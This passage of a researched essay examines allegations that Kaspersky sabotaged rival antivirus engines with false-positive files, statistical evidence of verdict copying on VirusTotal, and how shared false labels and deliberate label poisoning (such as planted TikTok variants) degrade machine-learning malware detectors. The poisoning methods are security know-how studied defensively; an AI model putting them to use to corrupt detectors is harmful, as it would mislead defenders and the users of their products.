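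A comment piece in The Register considered the accusation unlikely. It argued that Kaspersky had a lot to lose and little to gain, and that security researchers would probably have caught one of their own. The first point is good, because if Kaspersky had been discovered, it would have lost access to the samples and trust its own product relied on. The second is weaker, because somebody did send altered files to several of the world's largest antivirus companies for years, and nobody publicly identified the sender.

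Rivals also defended Kaspersky. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec wrote that his company had investigated the attacks without identifying the attacker, and that Kaspersky was not among its suspects. This is the most useful of the outside opinions, since Symantec had investigated and had no commercial reason to protect a competitor. But because Symantec didn't find out who was responsible, its investigation couldn't completely clear anyone.

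Boris Sharov of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity that he wasn't convinced Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked other vendors. He also questioned the timing of the anonymous accusations, which came when US-Russian relations were worsening. Discussing his own and Kaspersky's experiments, he said that a vendor which analysed every file itself would never be fooled in this way. That may be right about copied verdicts, but it doesn't refute the sabotage claim, because Microsoft ran large analysis systems of its own and still wrote a bad signature. By its own account, Kaspersky did too.

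VentureBeat concluded at the time that the attacks were real and that Kaspersky's responsibility remained unproven "one way or the other". It also said that the attackers' sole purpose was to damage antivirus companies and their customers, which the evidence didn't establish. Microsoft's researchers had thought the sender was exploring weaknesses.

### The emails about AVG

Two weeks after the first report, Reuters described emails that it said Eugene Kaspersky had sent to colleagues in 2009. According to the version published in The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, he accused AVG on July 23 of poaching his staff and wrote of a growing desire "to smack them with their falses". On October 7 he urged his team to consider "rubbing them out in the outhouse", an allusion to Vladimir Putin's threat against Chechen rebels. He noted that his European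 chief was "very positive about falses". A day later he wrote that rubbing out was a method "which we will DEFINITELY use", and complained that AVG might go public and earn a billion.

The emails don't describe the method. Former employees told Reuters that it was to cause false positives in AVG's product, and the word "falses" supports them. The emails may instead refer to a public demonstration, since Kaspersky was helping a German magazine use harmless files to expose vendors that copied verdicts at about that time. But the company didn't offer this explanation, and rubbing out a competitor would be a strange way to describe a demonstration.

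If the emails are genuine, they are the strongest published evidence against Kaspersky, because they show its chief executive wanting to do roughly what the former employees said he did. They also undermine The Register's argument that he would have considered sabotage too risky. But as Reuters acknowledged, they don't confirm that the company ever attacked AVG. The dates don't clearly fit either. In October 2009 he wrote about something the company would do, but four years of waves ending in early 2013 would have started around the beginning of 2009. Ben-Itzhak said only "about four years", so the first wave could have come before or after the emails.

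Eugene Kaspersky also claimed in the emails that he had done this before, in China in 2002 and 2003, and had displaced a market leader there. He called it a "rubber bomb", after a Russian joke about an explosive that keeps bouncing and doing more damage. A former employee identified the target as Jiangmin, a large Beijing antivirus company. Two former Jiangmin engineers, and a Chinese expert who had worked with both companies, said Jiangmin had copied Kaspersky's detections. The expert said that after threats and attempts to agree a licence failed, Kaspersky began to fake some of its detections in China so that Jiangmin's customers would have trouble when Jiangmin copied them.

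That story involves copied verdicts but no altered programs. What Kaspersky allegedly did resembles the 2010 experiment, except that it was secret and meant to cause harm. If true, the story would show that the company was once willing to harm the customers of a rival that copied its verdicts, but not that anyone there later doctored printer code or network drivers. Everyone who described it was anonymous, and Jiangmin's general manager declined to say whether his company had copied detections or suffered false ones.

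Kaspersky Lab (2015) answered that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. It accused Reuters of taking supposed statements out of context and speculating about their meaning, and repeated its denial. The company did not call the emails forgeries, although Eugene Kaspersky presumably knew whether he had written them. Reuters did not explain how it had authenticated the emails or say whether it had shown the company the complete messages.

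### What would identify the sender

No public evidence since then appears to have settled the question. The United States banned Kaspersky's products from federal computers in 2017 and moved in 2024 to stop the company from selling software to American customers. Both decisions concerned its alleged ties to the Russian government, which it denies, and not the alleged sabotage.

The files are unlikely to identify whoever made them. Making them took skill and knowledge of how particular engines worked, but someone outside an antivirus company could have had both. Wressnegger and colleagues learned which patterns commercial products matched without taking the software apart, and a capable criminal group or intelligence agency could presumably do the same. According to The Register, students and independent researchers also test antivirus engines with their own files.

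Much better evidence would be a record that one of the altered files was on a Kaspersky computer before anyone uploaded it to VirusTotal. After the upload, any subscriber could have had a copy. If a former employee had kept the working files, or the program that produced them, investigators could have compared them with the samples that Microsoft, Avast and AVG received. They could then have checked VirusTotal's records for when each file first appeared.

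Internal work assignments would also help if they named AVG as a target and were dated shortly before most of its 16 or so waves. One or two matches could be coincidence. Investigators would need the original messages and the mail server's records to authenticate the emails, and even authentic emails would establish only an intention.

Each incident would need its own proof, since evidence about AVG's samples wouldn't show who had altered Microsoft's. Comparing the files from all the victims might show whether the same person or tool had made them. Kaspersky could have contributed the files that it said had fooled its own product in 2012, but it declined to provide copies, according to The Moscow Times.

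## Measuring whether engines copy one another

Antivirus products can agree about a file because they are all correct, because they run the same licensed engine, because they rely on the same evidence, or because one vendor copied another. The seeding experiments tried to isolate copying, but together they covered only about two dozen files. To cover thousands of files, researchers have had to look for traces of copying in ordinary verdicts.

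### Shared engines in the false-alarm lists

Shared mistakes are more informative than agreement about real malware, which reveals little because good engines should agree about it. In AV-Comparatives' September 2025 test of 19 products, Avast, AVG and Norton had the same eight false alarms, and Bitdefender and Total Defense had the same seven, with matching names in each group. Avira, F-Secure and TotalAV also had identical false alarms.

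Bitdefender's seven false alarms also appear under the same names in the lists for G Data and VIPRE. G Data's product records which of its two engines made each detection. "Engine A" made the seven that match Bitdefender's, and "Engine B" made three more. VIPRE also had ten that Bitdefender did not. According to AV-Comparatives, a product that licenses an engine can differ from the original because it uses other settings, extra engines or its own list of clean programs, or because new signatures reach it later.

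All eight of Avast's false alarms are among Avira's 45, though the two engines give them different names. The length of Avira's list doesn't explain the overlap, since it contains only one of Bitdefender's seven and three of K7's eight. Gen Digital owns both Avast and Avira, so shared data is a likelier explanation than copying.

At least ten of the 19 products flagged Rustfmt, a harmless tool that tidies up code in the Rust programming language. Those ten detections carried only three names, one in each of the Bitdefender, Avast and Avira groups, so they probably came from three decisions at most. But researchers need repeated scans to see which product flagged a file first, because a list from a single month can't show that.

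### A year of daily verdicts

For their main collection, Zhu and colleagues chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. About half had at least one detection that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until the end of September 2019, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

The researchers counted 2,571,809 flips, meaning changes in an engine's verdict on a file from one day to the next. More than two thirds were what they call hazard flips, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back a day later. Every file with a detection on the first day had at least one flip afterwards. Only 1,352 files had no flips, and every engine called those files harmless throughout.

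Most flips had causes inside the engine. In 67% of cases, the vendor had updated the engine between the two scans. In another 15%, the same version with the same update date gave different verdicts, which the researchers could not explain. About 3% probably arose because VirusTotal runs many copies of each engine and doesn't update them all at once. On one day, CrowdStrike's engine briefly changed its verdict on 3,739 files, apparently because a newer copy scanned them that day and an older copy scanned them the next.

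These changes largely cancel out when a researcher counts detections, unless one detection is enough to label a file malicious. At that threshold, 41.6% of the files switched between malicious and harmless during the year. At a threshold of two, only 3.1% did. The count can also shift because VirusTotal adds and removes engines. According to *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, this makes any fixed threshold unsustainable. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) concludes that researchers can still label apps accurately with simple thresholds if they choose them well.

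### Which engines change together

A stable count can still be wrong if many engines share an error, so Zhu and colleagues also compared the engines with one another. They wrote each engine's verdicts on a file as a sequence of zeros (harmless) and ones (malicious) and divided it into seven-day bins. For each bin they recorded the number of changes from 0 to 1, the number of changes from 1 to 0, and the lengths of the longest run of ones and the longest run of zeros.

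In their example, engine A flags a file only on day 2 of a fortnight, and engine B flags it only on day 10:

- A: 0100000 0000000, which gives (1, 1, 1, 5, 0, 0, 0, 7)
- B: 0000000 0010000, which gives (0, 0, 0, 7, 1, 1, 1, 4)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives 5 × 7 + 7 × 4 = 63. Dividing by the lengths of the lists, √77 and √68, gives 0.871. Two engines that always behave identically have a similarity of 1.

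That score is high for two engines that never flagged the file on the same day. An engine that never flagged it would be even more similar to A, at 0.967. Days when neither engine flags the file raise the score a lot, so only scores very close to 1 are good evidence of a connection.

The researchers averaged the scores over all files and grouped engines whose average similarity was above about 0.99, which put 16 engines into five groups. Three of the groups have obvious explanations: ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, Avast and AVG had merged, and K7 had two engines on the site.

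The largest group contained Bitdefender, G Data, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, MicroWorld-eScan and ESET. On average, pairs of engines in this group had nearly identical sequences of verdicts for 98% of the files. For one file, the first five changed their verdicts on almost exactly the same days all year, while ESET did not. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,071 Android apps over 46 days, the same five were grouped together again, but without ESET. The five very probably share an engine, as the later false-alarm lists also suggest for Bitdefender and G Data. ESET may have matched them on the Windows files only because it was right about the same ones.

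The last group contained Microsoft's engine, Cyren's engine and two McAfee engines, and pairs of them matched almost perfectly on 97% of the files. Shared ownership explains why the two McAfee engines were grouped together, but not why the other two were in the group. Clustering can't distinguish a licence from a shared source or a copied verdict, because it ignores which engine changed its verdict first.

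### Influence scores

To bring in the order of events, Zhu and colleagues borrowed a method for studying influence in social networks. Suppose engine *i* changes its verdict on a file and engine *j* makes the same change within the next seven days. They count this as one case of active influence from *i* to *j*. The score is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = |*A*(*i* → *j*)| / |*A*(*i*)|

where |*A*(*i* → *j*)| is the number of such cases over all files and |*A*(*i*)| is the number of times *i* flipped. If *i* starts flagging 200 files and *j* follows within a week on 50 of them, the score is 0.25. Changes on the same day don't count, so two products running an identical engine in step don't appear to influence each other. The researchers calculated separate scores for changes to malicious and changes to harmless.

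AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed almost every other engine. No engine led all the rest, although Ikarus had the most influence overall on when others switched labels to malicious. Earlier papers had named F-Secure as one of nine reputable engines, so its tendency to follow others is a concern for researchers who rely on a few trusted engines.

The passive version requires only that engine *i* hold the same verdict for seven days before *j* adopts it, not that *i* change its verdict. The denominator is the number of seven-day stretches in which *i* held that verdict, so ten daily malicious verdicts in a row count as four. Passive scores were about a tenth as large as active ones, which Zhu and colleagues read as weak influence. But some of the difference comes from how the score is calculated, because an engine that flags a file for 100 days adds 94 stretches to the denominator,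 while a follower that joins it and stays adds only one case to the numerator.

In both versions, the same engines followed others in labeling files malicious. The active version fit changes to harmless much better, since engines tended to clear a file soon after others had cleared it and were little influenced by engines that had never flagged it. If vendors were copying one another, they apparently copied some corrections as well as detections.

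### Why changing later does not prove copying

An engine that flips frequently will often flip soon after another engine by chance, and the influence score does not correct for this. AegisLab made 359,221 flips, the most of any engine and 14% of the total, and F-Secure made the second most. AegisLab averaged about 25 flips per file, or about one change to malicious every 30 days. If those changes came at random times, AegisLab would follow roughly a fifth of any other engine's changes within a week. The scale for the active scores runs to 0.6, so chance could account for a third of even a very high score. A fairer test would compare AegisLab's changes in the week after another engine's flip with those in the week before it.

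The results for Android apps add to this doubt. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure, which had looked like followers on Windows files, became influencers on Android apps, while Microsoft, Fortinet and Tencent flipped most often. The first four may have been better at detecting Android malware and needed less help. But we would also expect this reversal if they had looked like followers on Windows files because they flipped often.

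Vendors can also receive the same evidence at different times. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that two engines may use the same outside blacklist but react to it at different speeds. A delayed licence update would have the same effect. In both cases the slower engine would seem to copy the faster one, even if its vendor never looked at another engine's verdicts.

In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) traced how such evidence travels. They sent a different harmless but suspicious-looking program to each of 30 security vendors. When run, each program contacted a unique web domain that the researchers controlled. It also left behind a copy of itself with a record of where it had been, so the researchers could see when a second company ran a file that the first had passed on.

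About two thirds of the vendors analysed their program, usually within half an hour, but only 17% shared what they had extracted. Four central companies collected and redistributed most of the information, and delays of hours or days were common. Domain names were shared much more often than the programs themselves. Many vendors therefore depend on the same few sources and receive information from them at different times, which could easily produce the order of changes that an influence score detects.

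Engines can make the same mistake before there is a verdict to copy. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of Zhu and colleagues' 80 disguised harmless programs, all new to VirusTotal, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The rates were similar on the first and last days, so most of these errors didn't need time to spread. The engines made almost no mistakes on the 156 undisguised programs. Many engines evidently treat the disguise as a sign of malware, though some could have learned to do so by training on one another's earlier verdicts.

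Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which engines to investigate, but they don't measure how much copying takes place.

### Newer measurements

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*, studied the changing verdicts again, using a far larger set of files. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, examined VirusTotal's web-address scanners, many of which are blocklists and work differently from file engines. They collected reports on 1.58 billion addresses over 30 months.

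These scanners often name the type of attack, such as phishing, as well as giving a verdict. The type can help reveal copying, as the name Bredolab did for Panda's test file. Among scanners that detected phishing addresses, 27% agreed closely with another scanner about which addresses to flag, but only 3% did so about the type. For addresses that spread malware, the figures were 5% and 3%. Choo and colleagues suggest that scanners that agree on the verdict but not the type may be working independently.

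That is plausible, but the type is an unreliable sign of copying. A vendor could copy the verdict and add its own type, and scanners often changed the type they gave. Sophos assigned at least two types to 85% of the newly submitted addresses. Low agreement on types is therefore only weak evidence against copying.

Choo and colleagues also used transfer entropy, which measures how much one scanner's recent labels help predict another's next label. They checked the method on CLEAN MX, which is known to submit many addresses to the phishing database Phishtank and rely on its decisions, and the method detected this dependence. In another pair, Webroot always flagged phishing addresses before alphaMountain.ai did, and the two had similar patterns of labels. alphaMountain.ai may have used Webroot's verdicts, or both may have used a common source that alphaMountain.ai checked less often.

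Which vendors led also depended on the kind of attack. OpenPhish, PhishLabs and Netcraft were among the earliest to detect phishing, while Kaspersky, Fortinet and Webroot were among the earliest to detect malware. Like the reversal on Android apps, this makes it unlikely that vendors divide neatly into those that investigate and those that copy.

### How much agreement direct links explain

In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), Joyce, Raff and Nicholas questioned whether copying and other direct links could explain most of the agreement between engines. They wrote that Zhu and colleagues had shown copying to be widespread, a stronger claim than Zhu and colleagues made. They analyzed 25.1 million VirusTotal reports, one per file, with scan dates from May 2006 to May 2016.

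For every pair among 93 engines, they calculated the share of files on which both gave the same verdict. They put these shares in a table, *D*, with a row and a column for each engine. They then tried to rebuild the table from simple components. Each component gives every engine one weight, which can't be negative, and predicts the agreement between two engines by multiplying their weights. In symbols,

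*D* ≈ triu(*r*₁*r*₁ᵀ, 1) + triu(*r*₂*r*₂ᵀ, 1) + … + triu(*r*ₖ*r*ₖᵀ, 1)

Here *r*₁ is the list of 93 weights in the first component, and *r*₁*r*₁ᵀ is the table of all their products. This table has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of every other. triu(…, 1) keeps only the entries above the diagonal, so each pair counts once.

A computer first finds the weights that account for as much of the agreement as possible without exceeding it for any pair. If two engines agree on 80% of files and have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, the first component accounts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and leaves 0.08. The computer then keeps fitting components to what remains until a new one would explain less than 0.1% of the total.

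Sixteen components explained 60.6% of the agreement about whether files were malicious, and 21 components explained 58.4% of the agreement about malware families. Joyce and his co-authors attribute the explained part to first-order interactions, which are direct links between two engines, such as copying, licensing and common ownership. They attribute the rest to more complicated causes that nobody has identified.

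They also fitted the model month by month, and it explained 73.7% of the agreement on average, a share that rose slowly over the decade. This figure isn't directly comparable with 60.6%, because the monthly version used more components and could give engines new weights every month. Before 2009 several components mattered, but by 2014 the first accounted for nearly everything the model explained. Joyce and his co-authors suggest that vendors first shared intelligence in separate groups and later across the whole industry, partly through VirusTotal.

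If the method separates direct links from other causes, the result shows that copying doesn't explain all the agreement, but not that copying is rare. The 61% combines copying with licences and common ownership, and the products of weights are the same in both directions, so they can't show who followed whom. Some copying may also be in the remaining 39%, because a vendor that adopts any verdict shared by three others, as in the ten-engine example, has no lasting link to a particular engine.

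The 61% has a more serious problem. Suppose two unconnected engines with unrelated errors detect 90% and 80% of the malware in a collection. They both detect 72% of it and both miss 2%, so they agree on 74%. A component with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 accounts for 0.72 of that 0.74, although the engines have no link. The same is true of any number of such engines. Two components, one made of their detection rates and the other of their miss rates, reproduce the whole table exactly.

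The explained share therefore probably includes a lot of agreement between engines that were independently right about the same malware. Its growth is ambiguous too, because the first component would also explain more if the engines' detection rates became more similar. More specific patterns are better leads. For example, AegisLab and Alibaba had almost identical weights in the first component throughout 2015, which may mean that they used the same source.

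Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from unrelated scanners that flag files at the same rates. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives kappas for three very different scanners, which checked 67,453 "skills", or add-ons for AI agents. The published counts imply that VirusTotal and a static code analyser agreed on about 87.5% of skills. But both flagged so few that unrelated scanners would have agreed on about 86.8%, so kappa is only 0.054. A similar correction to the table of 93 engines would make the remaining agreement much easier to interpret.

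### How many votes 60 engines are worth

Despite these connections, researchers often count detections as if each were a separate opinion. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, states that each VirusTotal engine "independently examines the file". It recommends labelling an app as malware if at least four engines flag it.

A standard formula from statistics shows what this can cost. If *n* engines have an average correlation of *r*, the share of them that flag a file is as reliable as the average of

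*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent engines. With 60 engines and a correlation of 0.3, this is 60 / 18.7, or about 3.2. Doubling the number of engines to 120 raises it only to 3.3, and no number of additional engines can raise it above 1/0.3. With a correlation of 0.05, 60 engines are worth about 15.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance is inversely proportional to the number of engines. Correlated errors cancel less, which makes the variance larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The calculation assumes that every engine counts equally and that their verdicts have the same variance. The correlation can differ between pairs, because the formula uses only the average correlation.

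The correlation must be between the engines' errors, so it has to be measured on files of one kind, such as harmless ones. If malware were mixed in, accurate engines would look dependent because they would all flag it. Neither Zhu and colleagues' similarity nor the agreement in Joyce and his co-authors' table is this kind of correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Counting each of Zhu and colleagues' five tight groups as one engine reduces 65 engines to 54, a much smaller loss, but this ignores the errors that engines in different groups share.

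Even a few engines that duplicate one another can make a detection threshold unreliable. Suppose a file is labeled malicious when at least four of 60 engines flag it, and each engine flags 1% of harmless files. If the engines' mistakes are unrelated, about 0.3% of harmless files will reach the threshold. Now suppose the engines form 15 groups of four, and all four in a group always give the same verdict. The average correlation between engines is only 0.05, but about 14% of harmless files will reach the threshold, because a mistake by any one group is enough.

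One remedy is to count related products once. The tool for naming malware families described in *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) counts products as a single vote if they give the same name and have a known connection, such as a licence or a common owner. This would help with Rustfmt, where ten detections carried three names. It can't help when engines without a known connection share a weakness, and Joyce, Everett and colleagues acknowledge that some causes of correlation are poorly understood.

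That remaining problem can be large. Zhu and colleagues combined the disguised programs with disguised ransomware and looked for a threshold at which at least 95% of the flagged files were malicious. They had to require between 45 and 55 detections out of 65, and at that level they caught only about half of the ransomware.

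## Malware detectors trained on shared verdicts

A false detection on VirusTotal can also end up in the training data of new malware detectors. Researchers usually build these detectors by downloading files with their VirusTotal reports and labeling a file as malware if at least a set number of vendors flag it. They then train a model to predict the label from features of the file, such as the permissions an app requests. Training uses only the label, not the individual verdicts behind it, so it can't correct for a detection that one vendor copied from another.

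### From detection counts to labels

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 in which one detection was enough to label a file malicious. Nine papers required two to four detections, and 15 required at least five. In 104 of the 115, the researchers collected the verdicts only once, so they would have missed any later correction. With a threshold of one, every engine's false positives become training labels even if no vendor copies another.

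Standards have probably risen since then. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) states that most papers require two to four detections, but it cites only five that do and five that accept one. A low threshold above one is reasonable for ordinary files. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, thresholds from two to 15 worked well as long as nobody had disguised the harmless programs.

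*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) labeled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It classed an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines had flagged it and harmless if none had, and discarded apps with one to three detections. Of the 369,906 apps classed as malicious, 58% would not have met a threshold of ten. About one in eight had exactly four detections, all of which could have come from a single engine sold under four names.

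When Haque and colleagues checked for newer verdicts, 0.8% of the apps labeled malicious had been relabeled harmless. Among those from 2017, the share was more than 5%. These figures leave out any mistakes that vendors have not yet corrected, so they are a poor estimate of how many false labels remain.

### Why shared mistakes do more harm than random ones

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 harmless files of 20 kinds, 500 of each, and 5% of them are wrongly labeled "malware". If the mistakes fall at random, each kind has about 25 wrong labels. A simple detector that gives every file the most common label for its kind will classify all 10,000 correctly. Even if a kind had only nine files, the chance that most of their labels were wrong would be about 1 in 30,000.

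Now suppose all 500 wrong labels are on one kind of program, such as those with compressed installers, because several engines treat the compression as a sign of malware. The detector learns that every program of this kind is malicious and will flag new ones too. Wrong labels still make up 5% of the total, but there are no correct labels for this kind of program to offset them.

The researcher may not notice, because the test files usually get their labels the same way. On such a test, the detector trained on random mistakes seems 95% accurate, although it is always right. The detector trained on shared mistakes seems perfect, although it mislabels 5% of the files.

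This makes it hard to choose a threshold by experiment. *MH-1M* describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model at each threshold to see which performed best, but that threshold may be the one whose labels are easiest to predict. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on ten versions of their data, in which the malicious apps had exactly four detections, exactly five, and so on up to 13. Average scores differed little, and they concluded that false labels were probably not the main reason detectors did badly on newer apps. They may be right, but repeating the engines' shared mistakes would have raised a detector's score in this test.

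Real detectors are more complicated than the one in the example, and a flexible model can memorise individual wrong labels, so random mistakes cancel only partly. Engines' mistakes are also rarely random, because an engine that misjudges one file because of a general rule will misjudge similar files too. If other engines copy those verdicts, the whole group can cross the detection threshold.

In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect using the names of malware families, which are groups of related malicious programs. They collected 8,172 malicious Android apps that human analysts had assigned to families in published reports. They trained classifiers on the analysts' names and on versions with some names replaced with wrong ones. They chose the wrong names at random in one version, and in another they matched the way a real source, such as Kaspersky's engine, confuses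 one family with another.

Kaspersky's names disagreed with the analysts' for 55% of the apps it had named. One classifier named 97% of the test apps correctly when it learned from the analysts' names. Its accuracy fell to 81% when 55% of those names were replaced at random, and to 54% when the same share of mistakes followed Kaspersky's pattern. A second classifier's accuracy was 90% with random mistakes and 55% with mistakes that followed Kaspersky's pattern.

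Kaspersky's actual names produced even worse results, at 45% for both classifiers. Some of this loss occurred because Kaspersky often used the broad name Agent, which is vague but not exactly false, where analysts had named a specific family. The experiment also doesn't directly test malicious-or-harmless verdicts, because the dataset contains only malware.

### Tools that merge malware names

Researchers who want family names for a large malware collection usually can't wait for analysts' reports, so they use tools such as AVClass and ClarAVy, which combine the vendors' names in a VirusTotal report. This is harder than counting detections because vendors use different names for the same malware. For example, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos all refer to the Andromeda family.

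The tools split each name into parts, drop generic ones such as "Trojan" and "Win32", and replace known aliases with a single name. They then choose the family with the most support. AVClass does this by simple voting. ClarAVy also estimates how often each antivirus product confuses one family with another, and weights its votes by that estimate. But it has no correct family names to learn from, so its estimates depend largely on how well the products agree. Products that share a mistake can make one another look reliable, unless they are known to be related and ClarAVy counts them once.

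Joyce and colleagues tested the merging tools on 3,095 malicious Windows files whose families were known from published reports. ClarAVy named the right family for 64% of the files, and AVClass did so for 54% at best. For almost 19% of the files, no antivirus engine had given the right name, so no merging tool could have found it.

Two tools that agree can also both be wrong. In Bai and colleagues' collection, AVClass2 (AVClass's successor) and ClarAVy each named a malware family for the same 7,243 apps. They agreed on the right name for 56% and on the same wrong name for 25%, so when they agreed, they were wrong 31% of the time. Both read the same VirusTotal reports, so their agreement adds little evidence that a name is right. Both tools, like Kaspersky's engine, gave the name Hqwar to more than 150 apps that analysts had called AppLite.

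Some of these disagreements are about the boundary between related malware families. ClarAVy often labelled Godfather, a banking malware family, as Cerberus, the family it descends from. Analysts may have relied on antivirus products when they wrote their reports, so the family names in those reports may not be fully independent of the products' labels.

Bai and colleagues found that the tools were much better at grouping related apps than at naming their families. When they kept only the 60% of apps for which ClarAVy was most confident, a classifier trained on its labels grouped apps almost as well as one trained on the analysts' names, but was still far worse at naming the families. Researchers can therefore use the merged labels to find related malware, but need better evidence to identify its family.

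### Planting labels for a detector to learn

False labels can also be deliberate. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, asked whether someone who can only upload files to VirusTotal could corrupt detectors that other people train on its verdicts. They altered Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag them, while keeping the apps harmless.

The researchers uploaded 160 of these apps, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one, far more than the usual threshold of two to four. To check that repackaging had not caused the detections, they also uploaded 20,284 apps repackaged without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at their request.

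Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating public data. They used 20,769 harmless apps from Google Play and 20,329 malicious ones, training on 80% of the apps and testing on the rest. They described the apps in three established ways. Drebin lists features such as an app's permissions and the network addresses it contains, MaMaDroid records the order in which the app calls system functions, and MalScan maps which functions call one another. They trained three kinds of model with Drebin. With MaMaDroid and MalScan, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

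In the first test, they labelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malware and measured how much real malware each detector still caught. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of harmless apps, because a product with many false alarms would be unusable.

| Detector | Malware caught with no false labels | With 1% of training apps mislabelled | With 10% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
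| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The false labels teach detectors to give some harmless apps higher scores. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the researchers have to raise the score at which a detector flags an app, so it misses more malware.

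The paper's introduction puts the damage from 1% poisoning at 15%, but in these results the loss ranges from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. Even those figures are imprecise, because each test included about 4,150 harmless apps. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore means about four apps, and the result depends heavily on which four. The neural network's score also varied widely between repetitions. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, no detector lost more than two points from mislabelling 1% of the training apps.

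A few false labels did much more damage when they all concerned one app. Lan and colleagues added five simulated variants of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the samples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine TikTok app every time, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it 80% of the time. The detectors remained about as accurate on other apps, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the problem.

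At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the MaMaDroid detector flagged TikTok 90% of the time with five variants, MalScan 80%, and the neural network 60%. The boosted trees never flagged it with five variants but always did with 500. The linear model did not flag it even with 1,000.

Lan and colleagues tested a defence that compares each training app with the apps most similar to it and removes the app if their labels disagree. The defence works best against isolated mistakes. The TikTok variants were similar to one another and all carried the same false label, so each made the others' labels look correct. With 100 variants in the training set and a false-alarm rate of 1%, every detector still flagged TikTok at least 90% of the time.

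At the stricter rate, the defence sometimes protected TikTok but made the detector much worse at detecting malware. For example, it stopped the MalScan detector from flagging TikTok but cut the share of malware caught from 63% to 15% or less. Against randomly mislabelled apps, the defence raised the neural network's detection by about 20 points and lowered the boosted trees' detection by about as much.

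The study shows that a few false labels in a training set can be enough to mislead a detector, but not how easily an attacker could get them there. The TikTok variants existed only as altered lists of features, and TikTok was the only target. If researchers draw a small sample from a large pool, an attacker would have to upload far more than five files to have five chosen. An altered app also loses its developer's digital signature, so a vendor could tell it from the genuine one.

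The attack also depends on a known blind spot in the detectors. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without one. It made eight detectors misjudge its targets 92% of the time on average, and the best of six defences reduced that figure only to 82%.

### When a detector joins the aggregator

If a vendor's engine includes a detector trained on VirusTotal's labels, and the engine runs on VirusTotal, its verdicts will help label the next training set. In a hypothetical example, three engines wrongly flag all 1,000 harmless installers of one kind, and a fourth independently flags 100 of them. A researcher who follows Haque and colleagues' rules labels those 100 as malware and discards the other 900, which have three detections each, so none of the installers enters the training set as harmless.

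A detector trained on this set will probably learn that such installers are malicious. Once it joins the aggregator, all 1,000 installers have at least four detections, and the next researcher labels them all as malware. A mistake that affected 100 labels now affects 1,000, although the detector's vendor didn't copy a verdict on any particular file.

The new engine will also flag installers that nobody has uploaded yet, which a list of copied hashes can't do. Even if the first three vendors correct their mistake, the new engine will keep flagging the installers until its vendor retrains it on better labels. The vendor could prevent this by training the engine on its own collection of verified harmless programs, if that collection includes similar installers.

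How often such loops occur depends on how vendors train their engines, which they rarely disclose in detail. Lan and colleagues did not assume that vendors retrain their main engines on public datasets or VirusTotal submissions, and their experiments went no further than the trained detector.

A seeding experiment could look for the rest of the loop. Cooperating vendors could flag a set of harmless files that share an unusual feature, then wait long enough for other vendors to retrain their engines. The testers would then scan new files with the same feature that had never been on VirusTotal, and compare the results with pre-seeding scans of similar files. An engine that flagged only the original files would probably have copied the verdicts. If an engine also began to flag the new files, its vendor would have either trained it on the false labels or written a rule based on them.

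VirusTotal's language-model summaries could spread false labels in the same way if the model receives the engines' verdicts along with the file and vendors or researchers then use the summaries as labels. Testers could check whether the verdicts influence the summaries by giving the model the same harmless file twice, once with false detections and once without.

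## How one language model's outputs and errors enter another

A student language model learns from every token its teacher generates, whereas a malware detector trained on VirusTotal's verdicts learns only one label per file. The student can therefore pick up more than its developer wanted, including mistakes, habits of style and even the teacher's name. Developers sometimes choose the teacher, but its text can also be in the training data by accident.

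### Routes from one model to another

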